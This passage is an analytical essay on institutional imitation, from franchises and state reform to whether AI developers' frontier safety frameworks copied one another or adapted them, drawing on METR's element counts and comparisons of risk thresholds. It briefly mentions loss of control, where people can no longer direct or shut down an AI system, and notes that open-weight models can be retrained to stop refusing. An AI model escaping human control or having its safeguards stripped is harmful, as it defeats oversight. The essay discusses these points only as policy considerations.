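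So it doesn't follow that people should always copy as much as they can. In *How Much to Copy?*, Csaszar and Siggelkow simulated firms that imitate a large or small share of a successful firm's practices. They found that the benefit depends on how similar the firms and their circumstances are, how much the practices depend on one another, and how long the imitator can wait for results.

### States that copy the form without the function

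The strongest evidence that copying an institution does not reliably reproduce its results comes from government reform. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation adopts the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere and so hides its failure to do what they do. Sociologists would count this as a form of decoupling.

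One of their examples is Mozambique, which rewrote its public finance laws after its civil war and installed a modern computer system that moved government money more efficiently. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a standard assessment designed by aid donors. But it averaged a B for its laws and formal procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials complained that the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

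A difference of one grade in a system that had improved is not a complete failure, but the Indian case is starker. In 1996 researchers visited rural schools in several states and found that 48 per cent of teachers were absent. In 2001 the government, drawing on advice from experts around the world, began a national programme that paid for buildings, more teachers, training and better teaching methods. When the researchers returned in 2008, more children were enrolled and many of the buildings were better, but 48 per cent of teachers were still absent, according to their preliminary figures.

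Separate tests across India found no systematic improvement in basic reading and mathematics. This may be partly because the schools had taken in children who would previously have stayed at home, and who may have started further behind. But that wouldn't explain why teachers were no more likely to turn up, even though India had acquired more of the visible features of a good school system.

Pritchett and colleagues think organisations can keep this going because they can earn legitimacy either by showing results or by following practices that experts recommend and other countries have found successful. Donors often reward the second, since they can easily report a new law or a completed training course at the end of the year. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission built a courthouse and a jail that each cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while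 800 cases waited for a hearing.

They add a second mechanism, "premature load bearing". A new organisation that looks like its foreign model may have to do everything the model does before its staff have the experience or public support to cope. When it fails, reformers can conclude that it needs more money or training, because the same design is "known to work: it works in Denmark".

To show how slowly states improve, they calculated how long various countries would take to catch up with Singapore. On one scale of government effectiveness, Somalia scores 1, Myanmar 2.5 and Singapore 10. If Myanmar started from 1 at independence in 1948, it gained 1.5 points in sixty years, or 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years to reach 10. Averaged over three such scales, the fifteen weakest states would take 672 years.

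These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. Singapore has been independent only since 1965, so a state can improve much faster than a straight line through Myanmar's history would suggest. The scales also rest on subjective ratings and don't record what each country copied. They show that many weak states have improved very slowly, as we would expect if copying forms doesn't work, but war, poverty or bad government could have the same effect. The evidence linking slow improvement to copying comes mainly from the individual cases, which the researchers chose because they knew them well.

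Uganda and Rwanda both had foreign models available, and what they did with them depended partly on what their leaders had to gain. *Overcoming the Limits of Institutional Reform in Uganda* describes three decades of reform that produced some of the best laws and procedures in Africa, many of which officials carry out badly or not at all. Yanguas (2017), in *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, found that Uganda's rulers introduced highly visible reforms to secure money from donors, as long as the reforms didn't threaten their power. In Rwanda, by contrast, the government protected various reforms because it wanted citizens to see the state as impartial and effective.

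Pritchett and colleagues accept some copying. They think countries should simply adopt an effective vaccine, and that there are a limited number of ways to stop hyperinflation. Their doubts concern work such as teaching, policing and judging, where thousands of people must use their own judgement face to face. For such work, they argue, copying the form is neither sufficient nor necessary for good results. The Netherlands, for example, gets school results at or slightly above the average for rich countries while funding students to attend a wide variety of schools, rather than running one large centralised service.

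Even if Mozambique and the Solomon Islands copied only written rules and buildings, as Alexander could reply, outcomes are hardly "largely predictable" if a government learns that something was missing only when the copy fails.

### Whether practices replicate or people rebuild them

Some scholars doubt that social practices are really copied. The anthropologist Dan Sperber set three conditions for calling one thing a copy of another. The original must help cause the copy, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, and whatever makes them alike must come from the original.

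Sperber argued that culture often fails the third condition. One person's laughter can cause another person to laugh in a similar way, but the second person already knew how to laugh, and the first laugh only triggered that ability. Sperber thinks people acquire much of their culture similarly. They observe a few fragments of what someone else does and rebuild the rest from what they already know. Their versions are alike because people have similar minds and face similar circumstances.

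The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen accept much the same conditions for copying but think that habits and organisational routines can meet them. A new employee who works beside experienced colleagues gradually picks up their habits, including some she would never have invented and nobody has explained to her. The routine can therefore outlast everyone who originally took part in it. In their view, copying can be imperfect as long as enough of the pattern passes from one group to the next.

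Mistakes can show whether new branches copy a routine from the company's template or rebuild it from their own idea of what it is for. If the template includes a pointless step and the branches carry it out, the information must have come from the template. If they leave it out without noticing, their staff are probably rebuilding the routine. Most organisations are likely to do some of both, so the dispute is largely about how much of each they do.

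*Making Routines the Same*, a study of an unusually exact transfer, supports a version of the rebuilding view. D'Adderio and Pollock spent three years observing a leading American organisation as it reproduced a facility for making high-end computers. They found that people had to keep working to make the routines "the same" despite constant differences between the sites. This differs from the usual picture among researchers, in which replication means carrying out a finished template in a new place.

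The franchise evidence is compatible with this. The chain needed area managers to keep visiting its outlets, and outlets drifted when the managers were busy elsewhere. Rebuilding an institution can still give predictable results if the people doing it have similar knowledge and someone corrects their mistakes. But if adopters supply much of the institution themselves, its record elsewhere is a poor guide to what adopters with a very different background will achieve.

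### Conditions for a successful copy

Comparing the franchises with the governments suggests four conditions that make a copy more likely to work. These conditions are inferred, because a photocopying shop and a ministry of education differ in many other ways.

To produce the same results, a copy needs a working original. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022), an earlier draft of the study by Ringov and colleagues, says that the chain spent its early years improving its routines, settled them in the second half of the 1980s and left them unchanged from 1991 to 2001. New owners could see the whole model operating in existing shops. Mozambique's reformers were following international best practice, and may have had no single finance ministry where they could see all the recommended parts working together.

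People also need feedback soon enough to correct their mistakes. In the calculation with twenty elements, if a copier who gets each one right with probability 0.95 can then find and repair half of the errors, the chance of a completely correct copy rises from 36 to about 60 per cent. The franchise collected data on every outlet each month, whereas the two surveys of Indian teachers were twelve years apart.

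People can correct a copy only if they can observe the outcome that matters. A shop's sales and closure are easy to observe. School enrolment is also easy to count, but it reveals little about whether children are learning, so a school system that relies on it can appear to improve while teaching stays the same. Pritchett and colleagues see promise in "Cash on Delivery" aid. A donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the result. The government earns nothing for merely making its institutions look like Denmark's, although the scheme works only as well as the target they choose.

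The last condition is access to the tacit knowledge of people who already do the work. The franchise gave new owners two weeks of compulsory training, half of it hands-on in a training centre, and its area managers kept visiting them afterwards. An outside imitator usually has none of this. Rivkin's second simulation, *Reproducing Knowledge* (the franchise study has the same main title), compares a firm repeating its own success with a rival trying to imitate it. Both find simple strategies equally easy to reproduce and highly intricate ones equally hard. At moderate complexity the original firm does better, if it knows more than its rival about why it succeeded. The rival could narrow that gap by hiring people who have worked at the original firm.

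## The case that developers imitate one another

An AI developer that reads a rival's safety framework is much like Rivkin's outside imitator. Its staff can see the text, but they don't know which parts matter or all the reasons those parts were chosen. They might copy it anyway, and sociologists and economists have each explained why a sensible organisation would.

### Three pressures towards sameness

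In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they called isomorphism. They thought governments and professions had become the main forces behind it, rather than competition eliminating all but the most efficient form. They described three kinds of pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, especially governments. The two sociologists had watched consultants work with WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut funding it relied on. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, the station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

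Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what will work copy an organisation that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training and bring similar ideas of good practice to each employer.

All three pressures probably affect AI developers. Developers promised governments at Seoul that they would write frameworks, and many of the people who write them belong to a small profession of safety researchers. Developers are also very uncertain about what they are doing. Microsoft, for example, defended its qualitative thresholds by citing a "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess these risks.

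Only mimetic pressure leads directly to imitation. Companies can comply with a government's request without reading one another's policies, and a professional may recommend a common practice after thinking hard about it. So the three pressures could produce twelve similar frameworks with very little imitation.

Researchers may also find isomorphism because they are looking for it. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that organisations become alike more often than they grow apart. But in Beckert's view, DiMaggio and Powell's article was so influential that other sociologists gave isomorphism too much weight.

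### Civil service reform in American cities

The classic evidence that organisations' reasons for adopting a practice change as it spreads comes from American local government. In the nineteenth century, city politicians commonly gave public jobs to their supporters. Civil service rules instead required cities to hire by examination and barred them from dismissing employees for political reasons.

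Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied when 167 cities adopted these rules between 1880 and 1935. Until about 1915, a city's own characteristics predicted when it adopted them. Larger cities tended to adopt earlier, as did cities with a larger middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by lower shares of manufacturing workers and illiterate residents. These cities seem to have been trying to solve their own problems.

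After about 1915, the same characteristics no longer predicted which cities would adopt civil service reform. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect a proper city to have a civil service system. They separately analyzed cities in states that required the reform by law, such as New York, Massachusetts and Ohio, and found that it spread quickly there.

Their conclusion about the late adopters relies on not having found local causes, but those cities may have had reasons that nobody measured. In *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (2003), Ruhil analysed 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that state and local factors largely determined when and where reform happened. The local factors included how a city elected its officials, how long they served and how many residents were foreign-born.

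City employees also had reason to want civil service, since it protected their jobs. By 1940, 51 per cent of the cities with civil service had a branch of the firefighters' union, compared with 19 per cent of those without. Some branches may have formed because civil service made organising safer, but others campaigned for civil service. At least some late adopters were therefore responding to local politics.

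The spread of safety frameworks looks somewhat similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building some of the world's most capable models when they published their frameworks, so they had plausible reasons of their own for writing one. The companies that followed in February 2025 were more varied and included NVIDIA, a chipmaker, and Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses. But twelve companies are too few for a statistical test like Tolbert and Zucker's, and the Seoul deadline could have produced the same pattern.

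Adoption stopping at twelve developers doesn't rule out imitation either. Hundreds of American cities still had no civil service system in 1962, decades after such systems had become respectable.

### How copying can be rational

A company may copy others even if its managers don't care about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen when people decide in turn and can see what earlier people did but not what they privately believed.

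To apply their model here, suppose that a safety framework is equally likely to be worth having or not, and that the answer is the same for every company. Each company's staff form a private judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time.

The first company has only its staff's judgement to go on, so it follows that. The second can infer that judgement from what the first company did. If its own staff agree, it does the same. If they disagree, the two judgements cancel out and, in the model, it chooses at random.

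Now suppose that both companies adopt a framework, but the third company's staff think it would be a waste of time. The third company can compare how likely all this would be in each case:

- If frameworks are worth having, the first company adopts with probability 0.7. The second adopts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of 0.3. The third company's staff are wrongly sceptical with probability 0.3. Multiplying the three gives 0.1785.
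- If frameworks are not worth having, the corresponding probabilities are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.1365.

The probability that a framework is worth having is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57 per cent. The third company should adopt one despite its staff's doubts. It would also have adopted one if its staff had been enthusiastic, so other companies can't infer from its decision what its staff thought. The fourth company is then in the same position, and so is every company after it, a pattern known as an information cascade.

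If frameworks are worthless, the first two companies' staff will both wrongly favour them 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the time. In another 10.5 per cent of cases, the second company's staff correctly doubt them, but the company adopts one because of the coin toss. The total risk of a mistaken cascade after two decisions is therefore 19.5 per cent.

In 21 per cent of cases the first two companies do different things, and the third starts afresh. When we include the cascades that start later, the industry eventually settles on the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly better than one company relying on its own staff. If twelve companies instead shared their private judgements and followed the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, they would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

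Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that even if private judgements are hardly better than guesses, the chance that a cascade begins within ten decisions is above 99.9 per cent. They also found that a modest amount of new public evidence may reverse a cascade, because everyone in it can work out that the consensus depends on a few early decisions.

The model fits AI developers only partly. Developers publish reasons along with their frameworks, and people who can see earlier evidence as well as earlier decisions eventually correct a mistaken consensus. A framework might also be worth more to a company with dangerous models than to one without them. The rush to publish in February 2025 also left later companies little time to observe earlier ones.

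The model probably explains particular parts of a framework better than the decision to publish one. A small developer may have no biologists who can judge where to set a threshold for biological weapons. If two respected companies have already chosen similar thresholds, its staff could reasonably adopt a similar one, even if they had doubts. They would learn little from the companies' published reasons if nobody had tested whether such a threshold prevents harm.

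### What the twelve frameworks share

METR's comparisons of all twelve frameworks provide the best available counts of what the frameworks have in common. METR recorded nine elements in March 2025 and repeated the comparison in December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Developers without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
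| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

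If each of the twelve frameworks had all nine elements, the total would be 108. The actual total was 84 (78 per cent) in March and 89 (82 per cent) in December.

These percentages make the frameworks look more alike than they are, because METR originally drew the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three companies were therefore bound to have all of them. The other nine companies had 62 of a possible 81 in December, or 77 per cent. That share is a useful measure of how closely later frameworks resembled the earliest ones, but it leaves out anything a later developer invented, so it cannot show that newcomers developed their own approaches.

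The nine later developers differed widely in how many of the elements they had in December. Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all of them, Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. If all nine were copying the pioneers, some were copying very selectively.

The developers' frameworks also became slightly more alike during 2025. Between March and December, METR newly credited Cohere with safeguards on deployed models, xAI with conditions for halting deployment, and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development. It also newly credited both xAI and NVIDIA with accountability. These companies may have read their rivals' frameworks and noticed what their own lacked. But California and the European Union were also setting out expectations that year, and METR's staff may have interpreted some passages differently the second time.

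A tick also doesn't show how demanding a developer's version of an element is. Meta and G42 both have capability thresholds, for example, but Meta's describe particular groups of attackers and what each could achieve with a model's help, while G42's are much shorter and cover only biological threats and cyberattacks.

### Shared terms and phrases

Shared wording is better evidence of copying than a shared outline, especially if the writers could easily have chosen different words. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Nine months later, Amazon published a framework with "Critical Capability Thresholds", for capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

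Amazon's term, "critical capability thresholds", looks like a blend of DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and whoever coined it had probably read both. The word "critical" wasn't necessary, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all use "capability thresholds" without it. But the term is short and made of common words, so somebody at Amazon could have come up with it independently.

Microsoft's resemblance to OpenAI is harder to explain that way. In 2023 OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft used the same four words in February 2025. Software engineers had used them for years to rate security flaws, so the shared words alone aren't remarkable, but the definitions are similar too. OpenAI places a model at "Critical" if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's "Critical" level includes "meaningful uplift to an expert's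 ability to develop a highly dangerous novel threat".

OpenAI's current version came out in April 2025, two months after Microsoft's framework, but OpenAI's 2023 version already contained the phrase. Two companies might independently worry about experts and new weapons, but are unlikely to describe it in almost the same words. Microsoft probably took this part of its framework from OpenAI, or both took it from a common source.

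OpenAI's second version defines only "High" and "Critical", while Microsoft still had all four levels in December 2025. Even if Microsoft borrowed the scale, it hadn't copied OpenAI's later simplification by then.

Other changes went in opposite directions. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, but by December 2025 persuasion was no longer one of its main categories. Google DeepMind had meanwhile added harmful manipulation to its framework. If the two companies had simply been following each other, both should have changed in the same direction.

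Similar names are even weaker evidence of imitation. According to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta's Frontier AI Framework had become the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October 2026. Anthropic had used "scaling" in its policy's name since 2023, but by 2026 the word was common across the industry, so Meta may not have taken it from Anthropic.

### How ideas travel between developers

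Developers had plenty of contact with one another's frameworks, which copying requires. METR was an early link between them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Anthropic developed the first framework in collaboration with METR. In August 2024, six months before the Paris summit, METR published an account of what the first three policies had in common, and anyone drafting a new framework could have started from it.

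The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for large AI developers, is another link between developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six have frameworks. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* groups most of the members' different terms under one heading, "enabling capability thresholds", and suggests that members might benefit from "harmonized practices". The Forum had published a brief on the components of a framework before the Paris summit, since *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* cited it in January 2025.

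METR's counts allow a rough test of whether Forum membership matters. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the Forum's members apart from the three pioneers, averaged 8.7 of the nine elements in December 2025, while the six developers outside the Forum averaged six. We would expect this difference if members learned from one another.

But the members are also some of the world's richest companies, and they could have written fuller policies without help. G42, which isn't a member, had all nine elements. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42 may have got the same knowledge from an outside adviser. With only nine companies, one or two different cases would change the comparison considerably.

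Researchers who move between organizations can also spread ideas, including tacit knowledge that no published framework contains. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. However, nobody appears to have traced a particular clause from one company to another through the person who wrote it, so this channel is plausible but undemonstrated.

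Some companies wanted others to follow them. The second version of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, included being "exportable" among its three principles. Anthropic hoped to set a standard that the rest of the industry would adopt. Google likewise described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because their "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

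Google's remark suggests a reason for copying other than uncertainty. If one developer protects its model's weights and a rival with an equally dangerous model does not, a thief can steal the rival's weights instead. A safeguard may therefore be worth much more when every developer uses it than when only one does. A developer that adopts a safeguard for this reason has thought about the consequences, so it is not imitating in the sense used here, even if it copies every word.

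### Copying or a common cause

The developers might also have arrived at similar frameworks without copying one another, because they were responding to the same things, most obviously the text agreed at Seoul. A company could have produced most of METR's nine elements by answering that text point by point. The British government had published its own guide, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, earlier.

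The dangers themselves are another common cause of the similarities between frameworks. All twelve frameworks except Cohere's mention biological or chemical weapons. A sensible person listing the ways an AI model might help kill thousands of people would probably think of those weapons without reading Anthropic's policy.

Developers also drew on older industries. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threat modelling came from cybersecurity and national security, and that the nuclear and financial industries have long treated catastrophic risks separately from routine ones. Governments also make this distinction. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. An engineer hired from any of these fields might suggest thresholds, tests and escalating safeguards as standard practice.

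Common causes explain the shared outline fairly well, and they also fit the way the frameworks differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks focus on the same few dangers and use similar methods, but define their levels of risk differently and differ in how often they call for testing. Some include deleting a model's weights as a possible response, while others go no further than pausing development. Companies that all started from the Seoul text would share the headings but have to fill in the rest themselves. A company that copied a finished framework should have picked up many of its details too.

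The Microsoft passage is much harder to explain by a common cause. The Seoul text called for thresholds, but it didn't contain a phrase about experts and highly dangerous novel threats. The dangers themselves don't explain the wording either, because people could describe them in many ways. An arbitrary detail that two frameworks share is evidence of copying.

None of the twelve frameworks contains a clause that plainly doesn't suit its company. Such a clause would be conclusive evidence of imitation. The closest is Magic's mention of biological weapons, since Magic builds coding models, but even a coding model might know some biology if it was trained on a wide range of text.

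A study of textual similarity could provide better evidence of copying than individual phrases do, but no one appears to have published one for these frameworks. Researchers would first remove any wording that also appears in the Seoul text, METR's sample language or the Frontier Model Forum's brief, then compare each new framework with every earlier one. A new framework should closely resemble one or two particular predecessors if the companies were copying one another, and resemble all of them about equally if they were working from common sources.

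Researchers could also check whether companies with closer ties, such as a shared adviser or an employee who recently moved from one to the other, wrote more similar frameworks than other companies facing the same risks. They would need to compare first versions as well as current ones, because developers have since had years to read one another's work.

Even a very high similarity score would show only where the words came from. Microsoft's staff may have compared several scales, judged OpenAI's the best and checked that it suited Microsoft's own models. Or they may have taken it because OpenAI had it and the summit was a week away. Only the second would be imitation, but the published text would be the same either way. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the drafts or the recollections of the people who wrote them.

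## The case that developers adapt frameworks to their own circumstances

Even if Microsoft took its risk scale from OpenAI, its staff still had to decide who would run the tests, which models to test, and what to do with the results. Some organisation scholars think decisions like these matter more than where a framework's text came from. In their view, people always change a practice when they adopt it, and much of what looks like copying is the work of making somebody else's idea usable.

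### How ideas change as they travel

Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges argued that an idea can't move between organisations by itself ("Travels of Ideas", in Czarniawska and Sevón, *Translating Organizational Change*, 1996). Someone has to turn it into an object, such as a document or a diagram, and people in another organisation then have to turn that object back into action. Because the second organisation has its own staff, habits and problems, it ends up doing something different from the first. Czarniawska and Joerges called this process translation.

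Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2017) explain in *Barbara Czarniawaska* that Czarniawska sees imitation as the main driver of organisational change, but thinks organisations imitate by translating, which means interpreting a fashionable idea according to their own understanding, traditions, needs and means. The results often surprise them, and Czarniawska doesn't assume that the surprises will be bad.

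The theory is hard to use as evidence because, if adopters always change what they adopt, any difference between two safety frameworks counts as translation, whether a team spent months on it or somebody deleted an inconvenient paragraph. Adaptation is a narrower idea that excludes such a deletion.

*Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely an adopted practice resembles the version before it, from extensiveness, which is how thoroughly the organisation uses it. An organisation can follow a practice exactly but only in one small department. It can also change the practice heavily and use it everywhere, which the paper calls "tailored" adaptation. As an example of extreme fidelity, the paper cites Jack Walker's 1969 finding that some adopters had copied policies word for word, including the typing errors.

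Ansari, Fiss and Zajac define fit as how consistent a practice is with an organization's needs, objectives and structure, as its members perceive them. A practice can fit badly for technical, cultural or political reasons, and they expect early and late adopters to respond differently to each kind of misfit.

| Source of the poor fit | Early adopters | Late adopters | Why the response changes |
|---|---|---|---|
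| Technical | Keep close to the earlier version but use it sparingly | Change it a lot and use it widely | People learn how the practice works |
| Cultural | Change it a lot and use it widely | Keep close to the earlier version but use it sparingly | Pressure to conform grows |
| Political | Keep close to the earlier version and use it widely | Change it a lot and use it sparingly | Scrutiny fades and opponents win compromises |

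Motorola invented Six Sigma, a method of quality control, but General Electric had more success with it because the method was a better technical fit for its existing management systems. American managers had a cultural problem with quality circles, a Japanese practice that relied on close-knit groups of workers, so they turned it into a looser idea of "participatory management".

Ansari and colleagues didn't test the predictions in the table. The predictions are also difficult to apply to AI developers, because a safety framework could fit a company badly in all three ways at once. Under these predictions, a late adopter would change the framework a lot if it lacked the right testing equipment, but very little if it felt pressure to look responsible. Almost any set of late frameworks would match one of the predictions unless an observer had established beforehand how the framework fit each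 company badly.

A published framework is also evidence only of fidelity. To judge extensiveness, an observer would need to know how many models the company tests and how much of its staff's work the framework affects.

### Two studies of American hospitals

The best-known evidence that early and late adopters behave differently comes from research on total quality management, a programme of continuous improvement built around customers and teamwork. In *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archives to study its spread among more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters customised the programme to make their hospitals more efficient, while later adopters used the standard form and gained legitimacy from it.

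Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss (2009) also studied total quality management in American hospitals, but they doubted that a wish for legitimacy replaces a wish for efficiency as a practice spreads. According to Ansari and colleagues, who include Fiss, the study suggests that both early and late adopters can have the two motives at once. It also found that late adopters who wanted to avoid losing social standing implemented less extensive programmes.

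The studies conflict less than they seem to. *Customization or conformity?* concerns the form of the programme and what hospitals gained from it, while Kennedy and Fiss were more interested in why hospitals wanted it. A hospital could adopt the standard version to look modern and still hope to save money. Kennedy and Fiss do undermine the inference that late adopters cared only about appearances. Seven AI developers published frameworks in February 2025, but their timing alone doesn't show that they were merely conforming.

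The frameworks also do not follow the hospitals' pattern. If late developers had simply conformed, all seven of their frameworks should look much like those of the three pioneers. By METR's counts, Meta, Microsoft and G42 match the pioneers closely, but Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, which published in the same fortnight, left out a good deal. Something other than lateness must explain the difference.

### What each developer changed

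Cohere's choice of dangers is probably the easiest to connect to a business model, since its customers are mainly businesses. METR's list of these dangers includes child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications or write software could run into discrimination or insecure code almost immediately. Its employees are much less likely to use the model to make a pathogen.

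NVIDIA also included unlawful discrimination, but it listed cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation as well. Its risk categories depend on what a model can do, what the model is meant for and how independently it acts. That makes sense for a company whose technology is used in many other companies' products, since the same model might be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. METR notes NVIDIA's emphasis on particular areas of use, but the commercial explanation is an inference.

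xAI and Magic relied more on numbers. xAI's main limit for biology and chemistry was that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, on a test it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. This measures whether the model refuses to help, and not how much help it could give. For a model that xAI runs on its own computers, the refusal rate is relevant, because users can't easily remove the safeguards. But xAI has also published the weights of some older Grok models. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so for those releases the limit would offer little protection.

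xAI set no such limit for cyberattacks. It cited outside tests in which its models performed worse than a human professional, and said it would keep reassessing the risk. Here the state of its models does seem to have shaped the framework.

Magic's threshold for cyberattacks was unusually concrete. In one version, the model would cut a malicious expert's costs of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. In another, a talented computer science undergraduate using the model, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Magic builds coding models, so its staff were best placed to describe this danger. Google DeepMind's equivalent refers only to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

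Naver's choice of categories is harder to explain. One of its two main categories was loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. Meta and G42 had no category for it. If developers chose which dangers to cover according to how capable their models were, we would expect loss of control to matter most to those with the most capable models, and Naver wasn't among them. Its staff may have been planning for later models, or following an international discussion in which this danger was prominent.

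Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One of its cyber thresholds concerned automated fraud, including romance scams, which suits a company that runs social networks. Meta said its tests would take account of automated AI research as an "enabling" ability that could make a model better at other dangerous things, but the framework did not treat it as a danger in its own right.

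There is a reasonable argument for that choice, since automated research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also separates it from weapons and cyberattacks for this reason, but still proposes a threshold for it because faster progress could leave people less time to prepare for every other danger.

Meta was also known for releasing its models' weights, which should have affected its thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier to represent the effect of different kinds of release. It is 1 when the public can use a model through the company's own service, and less than 1 when the company restricts access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

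Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model's weights multiplies its expected harm by 4. A developer that releases weights and wants to accept no more risk than a closed rival would have to act when expected harm, measured under ordinary public access, reaches a quarter of the level at which the rival acts. Genuinely adapting a framework to open release would therefore make some thresholds stricter. However, Meta's highest threshold applied only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is a demanding condition. Meta also set lower levels based on how much the model would help an attacker.

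Companies also gave responsibility for their frameworks to different people. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five frameworks with international standards for managing risk. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether certain safeguards are sufficient, and they share plans with the board and a separate trust. Microsoft assigns decisions to executive officers, and Google has an AGI Safety Council. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that these differences may partly reflect whether advanced AI is a company's main product or one of many. Microsoft has no trust like Anthropic's, so it could not adopt Anthropic's arrangement unchanged.

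### Chinese frameworks and a different legal setting

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. METR's list of twelve frameworks doesn't include it. The document offers guidance to developers in general, whereas most of the twelve set out what one company will do.

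Much of it resembles the Western frameworks. A "red line" marks a level of risk that developers should not accept, and a "yellow line" gives early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model, and beyond the red line it should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models and reported in a companion report that none had crossed a red line.

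The document is organised differently. Like an international risk-management standard, it takes developers through identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. The five Western frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared also set out how to assess and reduce risks, but such frameworks often leave implicit how they define risk and how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

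The legal setting is different too. Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Western companies needed no comparable approval for a release when they published the early frameworks, so safety depended more on the companies' own promises. A Chinese developer that already has to satisfy a regulator may see less reason to publish a framework.

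The two aren't full substitutes, because the Chinese assessment mostly covers the content a model produces. A model could pass it and still help an expert design a pathogen. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. These called for safety teams and red-teaming, but not for capability thresholds. Chinese developers have therefore adopted some of the same practices in a different form, but capability thresholds, which most clearly commit a company to stop, have spread least.

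### Three definitions of dangerous AI research

Comparing individual thresholds gives a better idea of how far the differences between developers reflect their circumstances. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry that AI might speed up AI research so much that people can no longer keep up. Anterola and colleagues compare the three developers' definitions of this threshold.

| Developer and version | Speed of progress | Compared with | Duration |
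|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice as fast | Progress expected without significant help from AI | One year, as Anterola and colleagues read it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times as fast | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase, since a company might progress faster just because it bought more computers. OpenAI's threshold can also be met by an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

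Anterola and colleagues show that doubling a company's speed and increasing it fivefold can gain the company the same amount of time. At double speed, it makes two years of progress in one year, so it gains twelve months. At five times the speed, it makes fifteen months of progress in three months, which also gains it twelve months.

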